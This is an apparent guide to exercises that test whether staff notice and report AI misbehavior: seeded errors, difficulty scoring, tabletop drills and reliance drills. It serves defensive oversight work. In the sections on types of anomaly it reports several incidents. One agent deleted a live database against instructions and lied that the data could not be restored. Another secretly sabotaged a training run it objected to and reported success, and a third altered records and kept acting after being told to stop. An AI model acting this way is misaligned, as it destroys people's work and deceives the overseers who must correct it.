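Organisers can turn each reason for silence into a condition they vary or a question they ask. The pairings below are proposals, and nobody appears to have tested them with AI systems.

| Reason for silence | What to vary | What to ask afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Doubt | A wrong figure, or an action nobody requested | How sure were you that something was wrong? |
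| Someone else will report | One recipient, or a group that can see who else received the output | Who did you expect to report it? |
| Deference | A manager calls the behavior normal, or does not comment | Did anybody's opinion change what you did? |
| Fear of blame | A named channel, or a confidential one | What did you think would happen if you reported it? |
| Effort | One click, or a form | How long did you expect a report to take? |
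| No known channel | A reminder of the channel some weeks before, or none | Where would you have sent a report? |
| No reply | A personal answer to earlier reports, or an automatic one | What happened the last time you reported something? |

Changing one condition at a time makes the results easier to interpret. When a test compares one recipient with several, each group counts as a single result, so ten groups of three people provide ten observations, not thirty. The useful comparison is between how often a single recipient reports and how often a group sends at least one report.

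The debrief has to separate people who did not notice from people who noticed but did not report. Organisers can first ask whether anything in the assistant's work that day seemed odd, then what the person did about it. They should show the seeded anomaly only after that, because some staff who see it will wrongly remember spotting it during the drill. The debrief should take place soon after the drill ends, while memories are fresh. Logs can support some of the answers. For example, if someone says they noticed the wrong figure and fixed it, the corrected file should exist.

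Suppose two departments have 100 people each, and each department files 14 reports of an anomaly. In the first, 70 people noticed the anomaly, and in the second only 16 did. The first department needs a better reporting channel or a manager people are less afraid to tell, while the second needs help with checking AI output.

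## Choosing the misbehavior, its difficulty and its frequency

An exercise can only show whether staff catch the kinds of misbehavior that its organisers plant. Organisers can choose what to plant by starting with a harm the organisation would struggle to undo and working backwards to what an employee would see on the screen just before it happened. This is better than planting whatever is easiest to produce, such as a misspelled name or an absurd claim.

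### From a harm to a seeded anomaly

*Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) recommends roughly this order. Organisers first identify what the organisation cares about, then ask how an AI system might do worse at it than a person working alone. The paper is a proposal and reports no trial.

The main example is a group of doctors who use an AI assistant to draft replies to patients. The harm occurs when a doctor sends a draft containing wrong medical advice and the patient acts on it. The seeded anomaly might be a wrong dose in a fluent email, such as twice the dose in the patient's record. The doctor has a fair chance of catching it because the record shows the correct dose. If nothing available to the doctor would reveal the error, even a careful doctor will miss it, and the organisation needs some other safeguard.

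Hunter and colleagues define overreliance on AI as trying to follow its advice on a problem one would solve better alone. An error about a rare disease the doctor has never studied would therefore test medical knowledge more than vigilance. The error also has to matter without being too obvious. If any mistake is serious and a person with enough time would make none, a small error is enough. If speed also matters, a quick draft with a minor flaw may be worth having, so organisers must decide how serious an error has to be before accepting it counts as a failure. If organisers can't set that threshold in advance, Hunter and colleagues suggest that they plant errors of varying severity and ask themselves whether they are comfortable with the ones people miss.

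### Types of anomaly

Organisers need to adapt published warning signs of dangerous AI behavior before they can use them in an exercise. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) lists seven indicators that people may be losing control of an AI system: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorised acquisition of resources, pursuit of a wrongly learned goal, and gradual drift in behavior. Most of these describe aims or long-term trends, which an employee can't see in one afternoon. But the report also gives some visible signs, including unusual permission requests, unexpected network connections and answers that differ from one user to another. The table below suggests examples, mostly of this visible kind.

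| Type of anomaly | Example to plant | Visible cue |
|---|---|---|
| Factual error | A reply to a patient doubles the prescribed dose | The patient's record gives a different figure |
| Ignored instruction | The assistant edits a contract clause it was told to leave alone | The tracked changes include that clause |
| Unrequested action | The assistant emails a supplier when asked only for a draft | The message is in the sent folder |
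| Access beyond the task | An agent summarising meeting notes asks to open the payroll folder | The permission request names the folder |
| False report of completed work | A note states that every invoice was matched to an order | Some order numbers are blank |
| Altered record | A payment disappears from last month's accounts | The version history shows the old line |
| Attempt to discourage checking | The assistant states that a second review is unnecessary, or that nobody can undo a change | The claim has no support, and the undo function works |

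A real case from 2025 combined several of these. As Tkeshelashvili and colleagues recount, an AI coding assistant deleted a live database during a freeze on changes, despite repeated instructions to change nothing. It then created more than 4,000 fake user records and falsely told the operator that the old data could not be restored, which delayed the recovery. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues interpret this as deception with a rudimentary form of self-preservation. Organisers can copy the pattern without deciding whether that interpretation is correct.

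Simulations are another source of examples. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a deliberate search for bad behavior by AI agents in a series of fictional workplaces. In one, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was working on a research project and had objected to a planned training run. It secretly replaced the data the run depended on with zeros, then reported that the run had completed successfully. One visible cue was that the project's diagnostic measurements barely moved. The agent disclosed the change only after the project lead asked whether the run had used the approved data and whether the summary left out any local changes.

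Gemini did something covert of this kind in 11 of 20 runs, while ten of the other models tested never did in a combined 200 runs. The researchers had tailored the scenario to a few models, so these rates don't predict how often staff will meet such behavior. In a drill, staff who suspect a fault will often ask the assistant about it, so organisers need to decide beforehand whether it will admit the fault, because a flat denial makes the exercise much harder.

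In another simulation, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 helped a founder who was closing a company. At the founder's request, it replaced a $35,000 transfer to the founder with a generic reserve in a file of company assets. In a different run, the model warned investors about the founder's figures after being told to stop taking actions. The altered file is the better choice for an exercise because few honest colleagues would defend it, whereas some would welcome the warning.

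### The NIST Phish Scale

After choosing an anomaly, organisers need some idea of how hard it is to spot. People who run simulated phishing exercises have the same problem. In slides from NIST, the US standards institute, ten click rates range from 3.2 to 49.3 percent. Steves, Greene and Theofanos (2019) argue in *A Phish Scale* that managers should expect such variation because some emails are harder to detect than others. A high click rate may mean that the email was hard to detect, and a falling rate may only mean that the emails became easier to spot.

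The current version of their method is in the *NIST Phish Scale User Guide* (Dawkins and Jacobs, 2023). A rater first counts the cues in an email, which are visible features that might reveal it as phishing. There are 23 kinds, including spelling mistakes, links that hide their true address, threats and missing logos. Every instance counts, so three spelling errors and two grammatical errors make five cues. One to eight cues are "few", nine to 14 are "some" and 15 or more are "many".

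The rater then judges how well the email's story fits the recipient's work, which the guide calls premise alignment. This has five elements, each of which receives an even score from 0 to 8:

1. How closely the email mimics a workplace process
2. How relevant it is to the recipient's work
3. How well it matches current events, inside or outside the workplace
4. How much it makes people worry about the consequences of not clicking
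5. How much training or warning they have had about such emails

The rater adds the first four scores and subtracts the fifth, because training makes detection easier. The result lies between −8 and 32, where 10 or less is a weak fit, 11 to 17 is medium, and 18 or more is strong. The two ratings together give the difficulty.

| | Strong fit | Medium fit | Weak fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few cues | Very difficult | Very difficult | Moderately difficult |
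| Some cues | Very difficult | Moderately difficult | Moderately to least difficult |
| Many cues | Moderately difficult | Moderately difficult | Least difficult |

### A proposed version for AI output

The adaptation that follows is a proposal. Its bands come straight from the phishing scale, and nobody has calibrated them on AI output.

The second element, relevance to the recipient's work, has to be replaced with plausibility. Relevance makes a phishing email more convincing, but people who know a subject well are often better at catching an AI system's mistakes in it, as the more skilled programmers were in the coding study. The rater therefore subtracts for the recipient's expertise as well as for training.

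Suppose an AI agent prepares supplier payments every Friday for an accounts clerk to approve. In this week's note, the agent claims that it matched all 214 invoices to purchase orders, but it actually skipped three.

1. Count the cues the clerk can see. The payment file has three blank order numbers, its last line gives 211 matches, and the time stamps show that the job took half as long as usual. That makes five cues, which is few. Signs in a log that the clerk never opens do not count.
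2. Score how closely the output resembles the agent's normal work. The note looks the same every week, so it gets 8.
3. Score how plausible the content is. A claim of 214 matches is about what the clerk expects, so it gets 6.
4. Score the fit with current events. It is the end of the month, when a large batch is due, so it gets 4.
5. Score the pressure to go along. Stopping the batch would delay payments to suppliers, so it gets 6.
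6. Score training, warnings and expertise. The clerk knows the process and has had a general reminder to check AI output, so this gets 4.
7. Combine them. The fit is 8 + 6 + 4 + 6 − 4 = 20, which is strong. With few cues, the anomaly is very difficult.

Designers can make the same anomaly easier in stages. If the agent skips 15 invoices, there are 17 cues, and the rating drops to moderately difficult. If the note also has an unfamiliar layout and the clerk has a week to approve the batch, the first element might fall from 8 to 2 and the fourth from 6 to 2. The fit would then be 10, which is weak, and the rating would drop to least difficult.

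These ratings depend heavily on judgment. Fifteen identical blanks in one column are probably not five times as noticeable as three, although they count for five times as much. Two people who know the clerk's job should score the anomaly separately and then compare their scores. The scale is most useful for roughly ranking several anomalies before a pilot.

### Piloting a range of difficulties

Organisers can pilot an anomaly on people who do the same job but won't take part in the drill. One group should know the output contains a fault and try to find it. If they can't, the anomaly is unfair to anyone who isn't expecting it. A second group should encounter the anomaly without warning. Having a few people do the task without the assistant also helps, because it shows whether people do better on their own.

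A small pilot can screen out anomalies that are far too easy or far too hard to notice, but it can't do much more. If all ten people catch an anomaly, the true detection rate could still be as low as about 70 percent, and if none do, it could be as high as about 30 percent. The coding study's pilot, for instance, did not show how much the study's defects differed in difficulty.

Detection rates can vary widely with the anomaly chosen, which is a good reason to plant several of different difficulty. In *Eyes on the Phish(er)* (2024), 115 students and staff at a university processed emails that included four phishing attempts. Thirty percent fell for the one asking for credit card details, while 70, 82 and 88 percent fell for the other three. An organiser who had sent only one of these emails could have concluded that most people were careful or that almost nobody was, depending on which email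 it was.

An anomaly that nearly everyone catches leaves little room to measure improvement. If 98 percent of staff spot it before a training course, the course can raise that rate by at most two percentage points. Such an anomaly also can't distinguish a good department from an excellent one. Careful and careless people will both miss an anomaly that is nearly impossible to spot, so it can't distinguish between them either.

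Very easy and very hard anomalies still have some uses. One that almost everybody notices can test whether people report what they see, though staff may not bother to report a glaring error. If a realistic copy of a serious harm gets past everyone, managers learn that human review won't stop that harm, but they learn very little about which staff are attentive.

A reasonable first set might include one fairly easy anomaly, two of medium difficulty and one hard one, assigned to people at random. If every department receives the same mix, differences between departments are less likely to come from the anomalies.

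### Why rare faults are easy to miss

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which is called the prevalence effect. It matters for these exercises because most AI output that staff check is in order. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, gave volunteers an artificial baggage-screening task. The volunteers missed about 7 percent of the targets when half of the bags contained one, and 30 percent when 1 percent of the bags did.

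People seem even more likely to miss targets that are extremely rare. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, analysed millions of searches from a luggage-screening game. Players found 92 percent of items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

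People don't always miss more targets when targets are rare. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no increase in misses for rare lesions, possibly because the task was fairly easy. In *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007), many of the misses were hasty responses that people could correct when allowed to. That suggests giving staff a short time to cancel an action after approving it. All of these experiments involved looking for objects in pictures, often for a few seconds at a time. Reading a contract takes different skills, so the effect may not be the same size there, although it probably goes in the same direction.

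Planting extra targets is one of the few remedies with some support. Wolfe's group later tried seven methods, including forcing people to slow down and having them search in pairs. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only a burst of frequent targets with feedback helped, and it also raised false alarms.

Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, scattered the extra targets through the task instead. Volunteers looked for a letter T among Ls and found more of the real, rare targets when the researchers added others with feedback. False alarms did not increase. In a second experiment, people looked for two letters, T and O. When all the added targets were one letter, people got no better at detecting the other. They improved a little when a fifth of the added targets were that other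 letter.

If staff reading AI output behave similarly, a year of planted factual errors won't improve their ability to notice an agent asking for access it doesn't need. Organisers should rotate through the types in the table, including the ones that seem unlikely.

### Threat image projection at airports

Airports have planted fake threats in screeners' real work for years. Threat image projection software inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag, typically for 1 to 4 percent of bags. When screeners suspect a prohibited item, they press a button, and the system immediately shows whether the software inserted it. If so, the screener examines the bag's image again without the fake item. Otherwise, colleagues search the bag.

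The largest body of evidence comes from *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, in which Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million projected threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They compared the results with nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through. Screeners who caught more projected threats also did better in the covert tests, with the odds of passing almost 50% higher for each standard deviation increase in projection score. Performance on planted faults can therefore predict performance on more realistic ones, at least when the two are similar.

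The scores still overstated performance. Screeners caught 79 percent of the covert items but a larger share of the projected ones, partly because some projected images are unrealistically easy. In earlier research that Buser and colleagues cite, screeners thought about a third of the images looked unrealistic. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, warn that such images may undermine the method. A seeded AI error could have the same weakness if its tone or formatting differs from the assistant's usual output, because staff may learn to spot drills without getting better at spotting real faults.

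Screeners detected a larger share of projected threats over the four years, but the researchers could not tell whether they had improved or were recognizing images they had seen before. As scores approached the maximum, screeners became harder to tell apart, and the number of projected threats needed for a reasonably consistent score rose from 93 to 189 per screener. The researchers advise replacing the easiest images once the average detection rate nears 90 percent.

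Another risk is that a screener assumes a bag is safe once the system shows that it contains no fictional threat. Similarly, an office employee who reports a strange action and hears that it isn't part of a drill might assume that all is well. The reply to a genuine report should make clear that somebody is now investigating.

Planted targets are not always the best use of effort. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting them did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each scan. For a few very consequential decisions, a second reviewer may well be more useful than a drill.

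### How often to plant an anomaly

Hunter and colleagues suggest seeding an error in about one of every thousand emails. A doctor who handles 40 emails a day, 220 days a year, would see about nine seeded errors a year (8,800 ÷ 1,000 = 8.8). If software picks the emails at random, some doctors will get four and others 15 by chance.

Nine seeded errors are too few to grade an individual doctor. A doctor who catches five of them, or 56 percent, could plausibly have a true detection rate anywhere from 27 to 81 percent, even if all nine were equally hard. In airport screening, Buser and colleagues needed about 100 projected threats per screener to reach a reliability of 0.7, which means that 70 percent of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners. They recommend at least 0.8 when a score has consequences for an individual. By the standard formula relating reliability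 to test length, nine events would give a reliability of about 0.17. At nine a year, a doctor would need more than 11 years to meet 100 seeded errors.

This is a problem for the reliance-drill proposal, which would flag a doctor who missed a seeded error as potentially over-reliant on AI. A single miss is poor evidence of over-reliance, though it can prompt a helpful conversation.

Pooling the doctors' results solves much of the problem. Thirty doctors would together meet about 264 seeded errors a year, enough to estimate the department's detection rate to within about six percentage points. The real margin is somewhat wider, because doctors differ and several may meet the same error. Comparing one half-year with the next is harder, because with 132 errors in each, a rise from 50 to 60 percent could still be chance. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using Threat Image Projection Data for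 Assessing Individual Screener Performance*, likewise recommend combining data, using a large and representative set of threats, and allowing for differences in difficulty.

Organisers could plant errors more often. The European airport projected threats onto 2.9 percent of bags. At that rate, each doctor would encounter about 255 planted errors a year, or more than one every working day, and would reach a hundred in less than five months. But the control team would have to keep every error away from patients, and doctors might reasonably stop trusting the assistant. Frequent errors would also keep doctors unusually alert, so the results would overstate how well they check when faults are rare.

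The right frequency depends on the purpose. To measure ordinary vigilance, organisers should plant few anomalies per person and pool the results across many people. To keep staff in practice, they can plant more, tell people about them soon afterwards, and treat the detection rate as a training score. A firm with ten employees won't get a useful detection rate if anomalies appear at a frequency of one in a thousand. It would do better to give each employee two or three carefully piloted anomalies over a few weeks and focus on how they responded.

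## Running a tabletop exercise

Before planting anomalies in a working system, an organisation can use an afternoon's tabletop exercise to find out whether a report of AI misbehavior would reach someone who could act on it. The exercise tests the steps that follow a report, from triage to containment, as well as saving evidence and notifying outsiders, which come up in most serious incidents.

The tabletop method is well established and needs little change for AI. Two US government manuals explain it. The Federal Emergency Management Agency's *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program* (2020) covers all kinds of threats and hazards, and NIST's *Guide to Test, Training, and Exercise Programs for IT Plans and Capabilities* (2006) covers computer failures and security incidents.

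### Objective and participants

Organisers should start with an objective that a discussion can test. FEMA wants objectives to be specific, measurable, achievable, relevant and time-bound, and gives the example of city staff alerting the public to a chemical spill within 15 minutes of hearing about it. For an AI assistant, the objective might be for participants to name a person on every shift who may suspend the assistant, and a route by which a junior employee's report should reach that person within 30 minutes. "Raise awareness of AI risk" is a poor objective because nobody could tell afterwards whether the session met it. Participants can work out whether a route exists, but they can only guess how long it takes until somebody times it in a live drill.

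The participants should be the people who would have to act. For a misbehaving assistant, that means someone who uses it every day, their team leader, the engineer on call, the manager responsible for the assistant, a lawyer and someone who deals with customers. NIST recommends that senior managers and operational staff first hold separate sessions and then a joint one, because they have different responsibilities. Separate sessions also help because few junior employees will admit in front of a director that they would probably ignore an odd result.

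NIST also advises training people in their roles beforehand and allowing at least a month to plan a simple exercise and three months for a complex one. An organisation with no plan for AI incidents can still hold a session, but it should be what FEMA calls a workshop, in which participants write a plan.

### Scenario and injects

A short scenario usually works better. NIST warns that participants given a detailed story often spend more time dissecting it than meeting the objectives. The facilitator still needs a page of fixed facts about what really happened, which FEMA calls the ground truth. Without it, the facilitator will improvise answers to participants' questions and may contradict a later inject.

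NIST advises specifying the time, recipient, sender, means of delivery and exact text of each inject. This advice is for more elaborate exercises, in which people carry out their duties in a simulated setting, but it works well in a discussion too. Choosing the recipient is especially useful because, if only one person gets the first inject, the others know only what that person decides to tell them, much as they would at work.

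Organisers should also write down the action they expect after each inject. If participants don't take it, the facilitator can use what FEMA calls a contingency inject, which is extra information that gives them another chance to act. Every document should carry a label such as "exercise", so that nobody forwards a fictional log to the real security team.

### The facilitator and the note-taker

Much of the facilitator's work is asking for specifics. *Test your scenario* (2026), a ready-made kit from the Australian government's National AI Centre, includes a guide that gives the example of a participant saying "We would check the policy". The facilitator should then ask which policy, who owns it and where it is recorded. It also helps to have the participant open the policy or ring the emergency number during the exercise, because discussion alone won't reveal that a number is outdated if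 everybody trusts it.

Participants also need to feel able to give unflattering answers. FEMA advises reminding them that they are making decisions in a "no-fault environment", and the Australian guide has the facilitator open by explaining that the exercise is meant to find gaps in systems, not to blame individuals. Asking everyone to write down their answer before the discussion starts may also help, since the first senior person to speak can otherwise decide the answer for the whole group.

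A second person takes notes and needs the evaluation criteria in advance. The notes should cover what participants would do, whom they would tell and which questions nobody could answer. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes exercises at the research organisation RAND in which note-takers also recorded needs that the discussion implied but nobody stated. The note-taker should also record unspoken assumptions, such as that the on-call engineer can suspend the assistant, and somebody should check them.

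### An example: the altered payment plans

In this invented example for a 90-minute session, an energy supplier uses an AI assistant that answers customers' emails and changes their monthly payments when they ask. The facilitator spends ten minutes on introductions, gives out an inject every ten minutes, and keeps the last 20 minutes for review.

| Minute | Fictional time and delivery | What the recipient learns | What participants must decide |
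|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Tuesday 10:10, a card for the junior adviser only | A customer's monthly payment has dropped from £120 to £45. The assistant's note gives the reason as "customer request", but the customer's emails contain no such request. The customer may have phoned. | Does the adviser tell anyone? Whom, and in what words? |
| 20 | Tuesday 10:40, a message from the deputy team leader to the adviser | "It does that sometimes. Just change it back." | Does the matter end there? Does anyone record it? |
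| 30 | Tuesday 13:15, a call from another office to the team leader | An adviser there has found two similar changes. All three came after a software update on Thursday. | Who should know now, and who finds out how many accounts have changed? |
| 40 | Tuesday 14:00, an email from a data analyst to everyone | The assistant has changed 41 payment plans since the update with no request on file. Suspending it would leave 900 emails a day unanswered. The manager responsible for it is on a flight until 19:00. | Who may suspend the assistant, and do they? |
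| 50 | Tuesday 16:30, an email from the vendor to the on-call engineer | The vendor will install a fix at 18:00, which will erase the assistant's activity log. | What must the company save, and who can delay the fix? |
| 60 | Wednesday 09:00, a call from a customer to the team leader | The assistant sent this customer another person's name, address and payment history. Another payment plan changed overnight, after staff had suspended the assistant. | Whom must the company notify outside, and by when? What is still running? |

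The ground truth is that the update made the assistant confuse customers who share a surname. The assistant applied one customer's request to another's account, and sometimes sent one customer's details to another. Approved changes wait in a queue until a separate program applies them at night. Because that program has its own login, it keeps running when the assistant is suspended. If participants never suspended the assistant, the facilitator changes the last inject to say that nine more plans changed overnight.

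The first sign is deliberately weak. It has a reasonable innocent explanation, which the adviser can test by checking the call records or asking the customer. If the adviser says they would correct the payment and move on, that is a useful answer, and the facilitator should ask why before continuing. The call from the other office then serves as a contingency inject, because it reaches the team leader whether or not the adviser reported anything.

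The deputy's message tests whether a casual reassurance ends the matter. The reassurance is plausible because the deputy has seen isolated mistakes before and doesn't know about the other office. A good response is to put the account back, keep a copy of the wrong entry and send a report anyway. The note-taker should also record whether the adviser's wording changes as others pass it on. "Payment changed without a request" can easily become "a billing query" by the time it reaches the engineer.

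At 14:00 participants have to weigh a known drawback against an uncertain harm. Some will look for a compromise, such as letting the assistant answer emails but not change payments. This is often sensible if someone present knows how to do it. The facilitator can ask the engineer to describe each step and say which login it needs.

The vendor's fix would repair the system but make it harder to find out what the system did. Before 18:00 the company needs copies of the activity log, the 41 account histories, the assistant's instructions and settings, its version number and the emails it sent. With only the log, the company could not work out whose details went to whom.

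### Deadlines for notifying outsiders

The lawyer should bring a one-page list of the notification deadlines that could apply, so that participants can spend the time making decisions. For each law, the list should show which organisations it covers, which incidents they must report, what event starts the reporting period, how long that period lasts and when the duty takes effect. An AI developer should check California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act, using the current text of each, since the EU amended its act in 2026. Data-protection law, the industry regulator and the vendor contract may matter more for a company that only uses an assistant, like the energy supplier.

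Participants should discuss when the clock for sending the notice started. The adviser saw an unexplained change at 10:10 on Tuesday, the analyst counted 41 at 14:00, and the customer reported the leaked details at 09:00 on Wednesday. The first and last of these events were nearly 23 hours apart. The lawyer should answer whether the adviser's knowledge counts as the company's, which may depend on the law. Someone also has to be responsible for sending the notice and deciding what to say while the facts are incomplete.

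### Review and repairs

The review starts as soon as the discussion ends. NIST has the facilitator ask participants what they did well, where they need more training and which parts of the plan need updating. According to the *CTEP Facilitator Evaluator Handbook* (2020) from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, the facilitators and note-takers then meet without the participants to reconcile their accounts, and each names three strengths and three areas for improvement.

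For each problem, FEMA's method is to compare what happened with what the plan required and then look for the underlying cause. If the adviser would have told the wrong person, the cause might be that new staff never learn about the reporting channel, perhaps because nobody is responsible for the induction course. Telling only this adviser the right address would leave the next recruit with the same problem.

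FEMA then calls for an after-action meeting, where participants agree on corrective actions, each with an owner and a deadline. The Australian guide aims for only one to three actions that the organisation could realistically make progress on within a few months. That limit seems wise, because an organisation is unlikely to complete a list of 20. After its session, the energy supplier might agree on the following actions.

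| Gap | Repair | Owner | Due | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody could suspend the assistant while its manager was flying | Name a deputy for every shift and give them access | Head of customer service | 2 weeks | A deputy suspends a test copy |
| The vendor's fix would have erased the log | Copy the log every day to storage the vendor can't alter | IT manager | 6 weeks | Someone retrieves an entry from before the last update |
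| Staff could not agree when the problem was serious enough to act | Remove the assistant's power to change payments after two unexplained changes in one day | Manager responsible for the assistant | 4 weeks | Another team works through a similar scenario |

The threshold in the last row matters because staff without a clear trigger may spend time debating what they are facing instead of responding to it. This happened in three exercises that RAND Europe ran for senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France, as Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026) report in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found that AI developers also lacked clear thresholds for when a loss of control over an AI system should trigger an emergency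 response. They recommend that developers write escalation protocols and practise them regularly. The threshold of two unexplained changes is arbitrary, but staff can apply it without a meeting, and the company can adjust it later.

### Proof drills

In most tabletop exercises, someone will probably say they would check the logs. A proof drill tests whether the logs contain the information they would need. In The Regulatory Review's *Effective AI Oversight Through Proof Drills*, Kostakis Bouzoukas, who works on the governance of large software systems, proposes that a team from several departments regularly reconstruct one recent AI-influenced decision within a time limit. Bouzoukas suggests starting with 72 hours for some kinds of work and adjusting the limit to the risk. The article does not report a trial of the method.

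The team has to produce a small file that an independent reviewer can follow from beginning to end. It contains four kinds of record:

1. What happened: the input, the AI system's output, the action taken and any human edits, all with times
2. What was running: the model or software version, its instructions and main settings, and who approved any important changes
3. What the decision relied on: the main pieces of information behind it and where they came from
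4. Who was responsible: the named owner, the checks that took place, monitoring data from the period, and the reasons for any changes made afterwards

In Bouzoukas's example, an AI tool ranks a customer's safety complaint as low priority. The firm can show an inquiry its ethics statement and a chart of its committees, but not the record that links the complaint to the tool's output, any human review and the final ranking. The inquiry then has to rely on inference. The gap does not prove wrongdoing, but Bouzoukas argues that it should lead to a repair with a named owner, followed by a retest.

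To limit the work, Bouzoukas would include only decisions where the AI system's output changed a consequential step, such as where a case went or how urgently staff treated it. Teams can redact personal data as long as a reviewer can still trace and verify the evidence.

The energy supplier could ask for the file on one payment plan that its assistant changed last month. Someone outside the team should choose the case at random, because the team will tend to prefer a well-documented one. Several cases make a better test than one. If a fifth of all cases have missing records, one random case has a 20 percent chance of exposing the problem, while five have a 67 percent chance (1 − 0.8⁵). At least one case should predate the most recent software update, since old settings are easy to lose.

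A proof drill also gives firmer evidence than a discussion, because the team either produces the file or doesn't. But someone else has already chosen which decision to examine, so the drill doesn't test whether anyone would have questioned it.

### AI exercises so far

Most of the larger AI exercises have been for governments. In June 2024, CISA held a first exercise at a Microsoft site in Virginia on responding to a cyberattack involving an AI-enabled system. More than 50 AI experts from government and industry took part, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Conducts First AI Cyber Incident Response Exercise*. In a second exercise, AI companies and critical infrastructure operators tested a draft playbook for working together on such incidents, according to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*. The Institute for Security and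 Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes another exercise, in which participants played US agencies and foreign governments.

| Exercise | Purpose | Length and participants | How it opens | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National AI Centre, 2026 | Find gaps in an organisation's AI policies and oversight | 60 minutes, 3 to 5 people | In one of three scenarios, a chatbot gives customers misleading information | A kit for others to use, with no results reported |
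| CISA, 2024 | Improve cooperation between government and industry | Four hours, more than 50 people | A cyberattack involves an AI-enabled system | Lessons for the playbook |
| Smith and colleagues, 2025 | Explore how the US government should respond to rogue AI agents | Two hours, 11 to 14 people in each of four runs | A cyberattack has killed 26 people | Preferred responses depended on who was behind the attack |
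| Shamir and colleagues, 2026 | Help senior officials prepare for AI risks | Two rounds, 15 to 20 people in each of three sessions | Criminals exploit a government-backed AI model for cyberattacks | Officials needed agreed thresholds |
| Institute for Security and Technology, 2025 | Practise decisions based on incomplete intelligence | One workshop | Ambiguous intelligence suggests that an AI lab may have lost control of a system | One attendee said there was no plan or manual for such events |

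The Australian session takes at most five person-hours, apart from preparation, while CISA's took more than 200. A small firm can easily run the Australian version every few months. Its other two scenarios, about a recruitment tool that may be unfair and a grant application with inaccurate citations, are also close to ordinary office work.

In the first round of RAND's exercise, Robot Insurgency, participants did not know who had launched the attack. They favored incompatible responses depending on whether they suspected China, terrorists or a rogue AI agent, so they also looked for steps that would make sense in every case, such as isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised. A facilitator can likewise ask the energy supplier's staff which steps would make sense whether the cause is a bug, an intruder or a customer's forgotten phone call. Saving the records is one such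 step. At the end, RAND's facilitator also asked participants to reconsider their first decisions given what they had since learned, which would be worth a few minutes in any review.

These sessions mainly produce participants' opinions about what they would need. In RAND's four runs, analysts from RAND and other organisations filled 33 of the 50 places, and current or former government officials filled the other 17. Their discussions can reveal that a plan is missing, but they are weak evidence of how a real government would perform.

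None of the five exercises tests whether ordinary staff notice a problem. CISA's exercise and both of RAND's begin once an attack is under way. The Institute for Security and Technology's exercise starts with uncertain signs, but they have already reached national security officials. The Australian kit comes closest, because staff can take part and the trouble begins with a chatbot's everyday answers, but the facilitator reads the problem aloud.

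### Why noticing needs a different test

The payment-plan scenario starts earlier but has the same limitation. The adviser's card shows a single suspicious change, which at work would be one line among hundreds. People who know the exercise is about AI misbehavior will also be looking for it, so finding the change is weak evidence that they would notice it during normal work.

FEMA recommends discussions for reviewing a plan. To assess whether people can put the plan into practice, it recommends exercises in which they actually carry out their duties.

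A rough calculation shows how much a tabletop exercise can achieve. Suppose that 14 percent of staff who meet an anomaly notice and report it, as in the earlier example based on the coding study, and that triage, escalation and containment each work 80 percent of the time. The chance that one person's encounter ends in containment is then about 7 percent (0.14 × 0.8³). If running a good exercise and quickly fixing the problems it reveals raises all three success rates to 95 percent, that chance rises to 12 percent. This is a large improvement for an afternoon's work, but even perfect handling of reports could not raise the chance above 14 percent. To learn its own reporting rate, and whether that rate is improving, an organisation has to put an anomaly in front of people who aren't expecting one.

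## Running a live drill with a misbehaving assistant

The most detailed plan for a live drill is the reliance drill, which Hunter and colleagues presented at a 2024 workshop of NeurIPS, a machine learning conference. Nobody appears to have published a trial of it since, so an organisation that wants to run a drill has to combine the proposal with practice from cybersecurity and lessons from AI tests that went wrong.

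### The reliance-drill proposal

Hunter and colleagues define a reliance drill as an exercise that deliberately makes a real AI system less effective, to test whether a user tries to follow its advice on a problem they would solve better alone. The plan for a drill has five steps.

1. Decide how to impair the AI system.
2. Assess the risk. An unannounced drill during ordinary work gives the most accurate picture, but organisers must be confident that they can end it before anyone comes to harm. Time pressure, irreversible decisions and a lack of fail-safes are reasons to use a training environment instead. For nuclear command and control, Hunter and colleagues would never allow a drill on the working system.
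3. Conduct the drill.
4. Monitor collateral harm. Organisers first check whether the user followed the bad advice, and repair any damage. Later they watch for staff who have become anxious, who now reject good advice, or who have switched to unmonitored AI tools from the internet.
5. Correct over-reliance. A warning comes first, then a training course for people who keep missing errors. If many people miss them, the organisation may need to add fail-safes or, in an extreme case, stop using the AI system.

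In the example of doctors who send AI-drafted emails to patients, a prompt would make the assistant add the errors. The email system could block outgoing emails during the drill, and a doctor who tried to send the faulty draft would learn of the mistake immediately. Hunter and colleagues consider the risk relatively low because most of these emails are not urgent and doctors could suspend the drills when a reply cannot wait.

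The risk is low only if somebody makes sure, for each seeded error, that the patient gets a correct reply without much delay. The 264 seeded errors a year calculated earlier for 30 doctors come to slightly more than one every working day.

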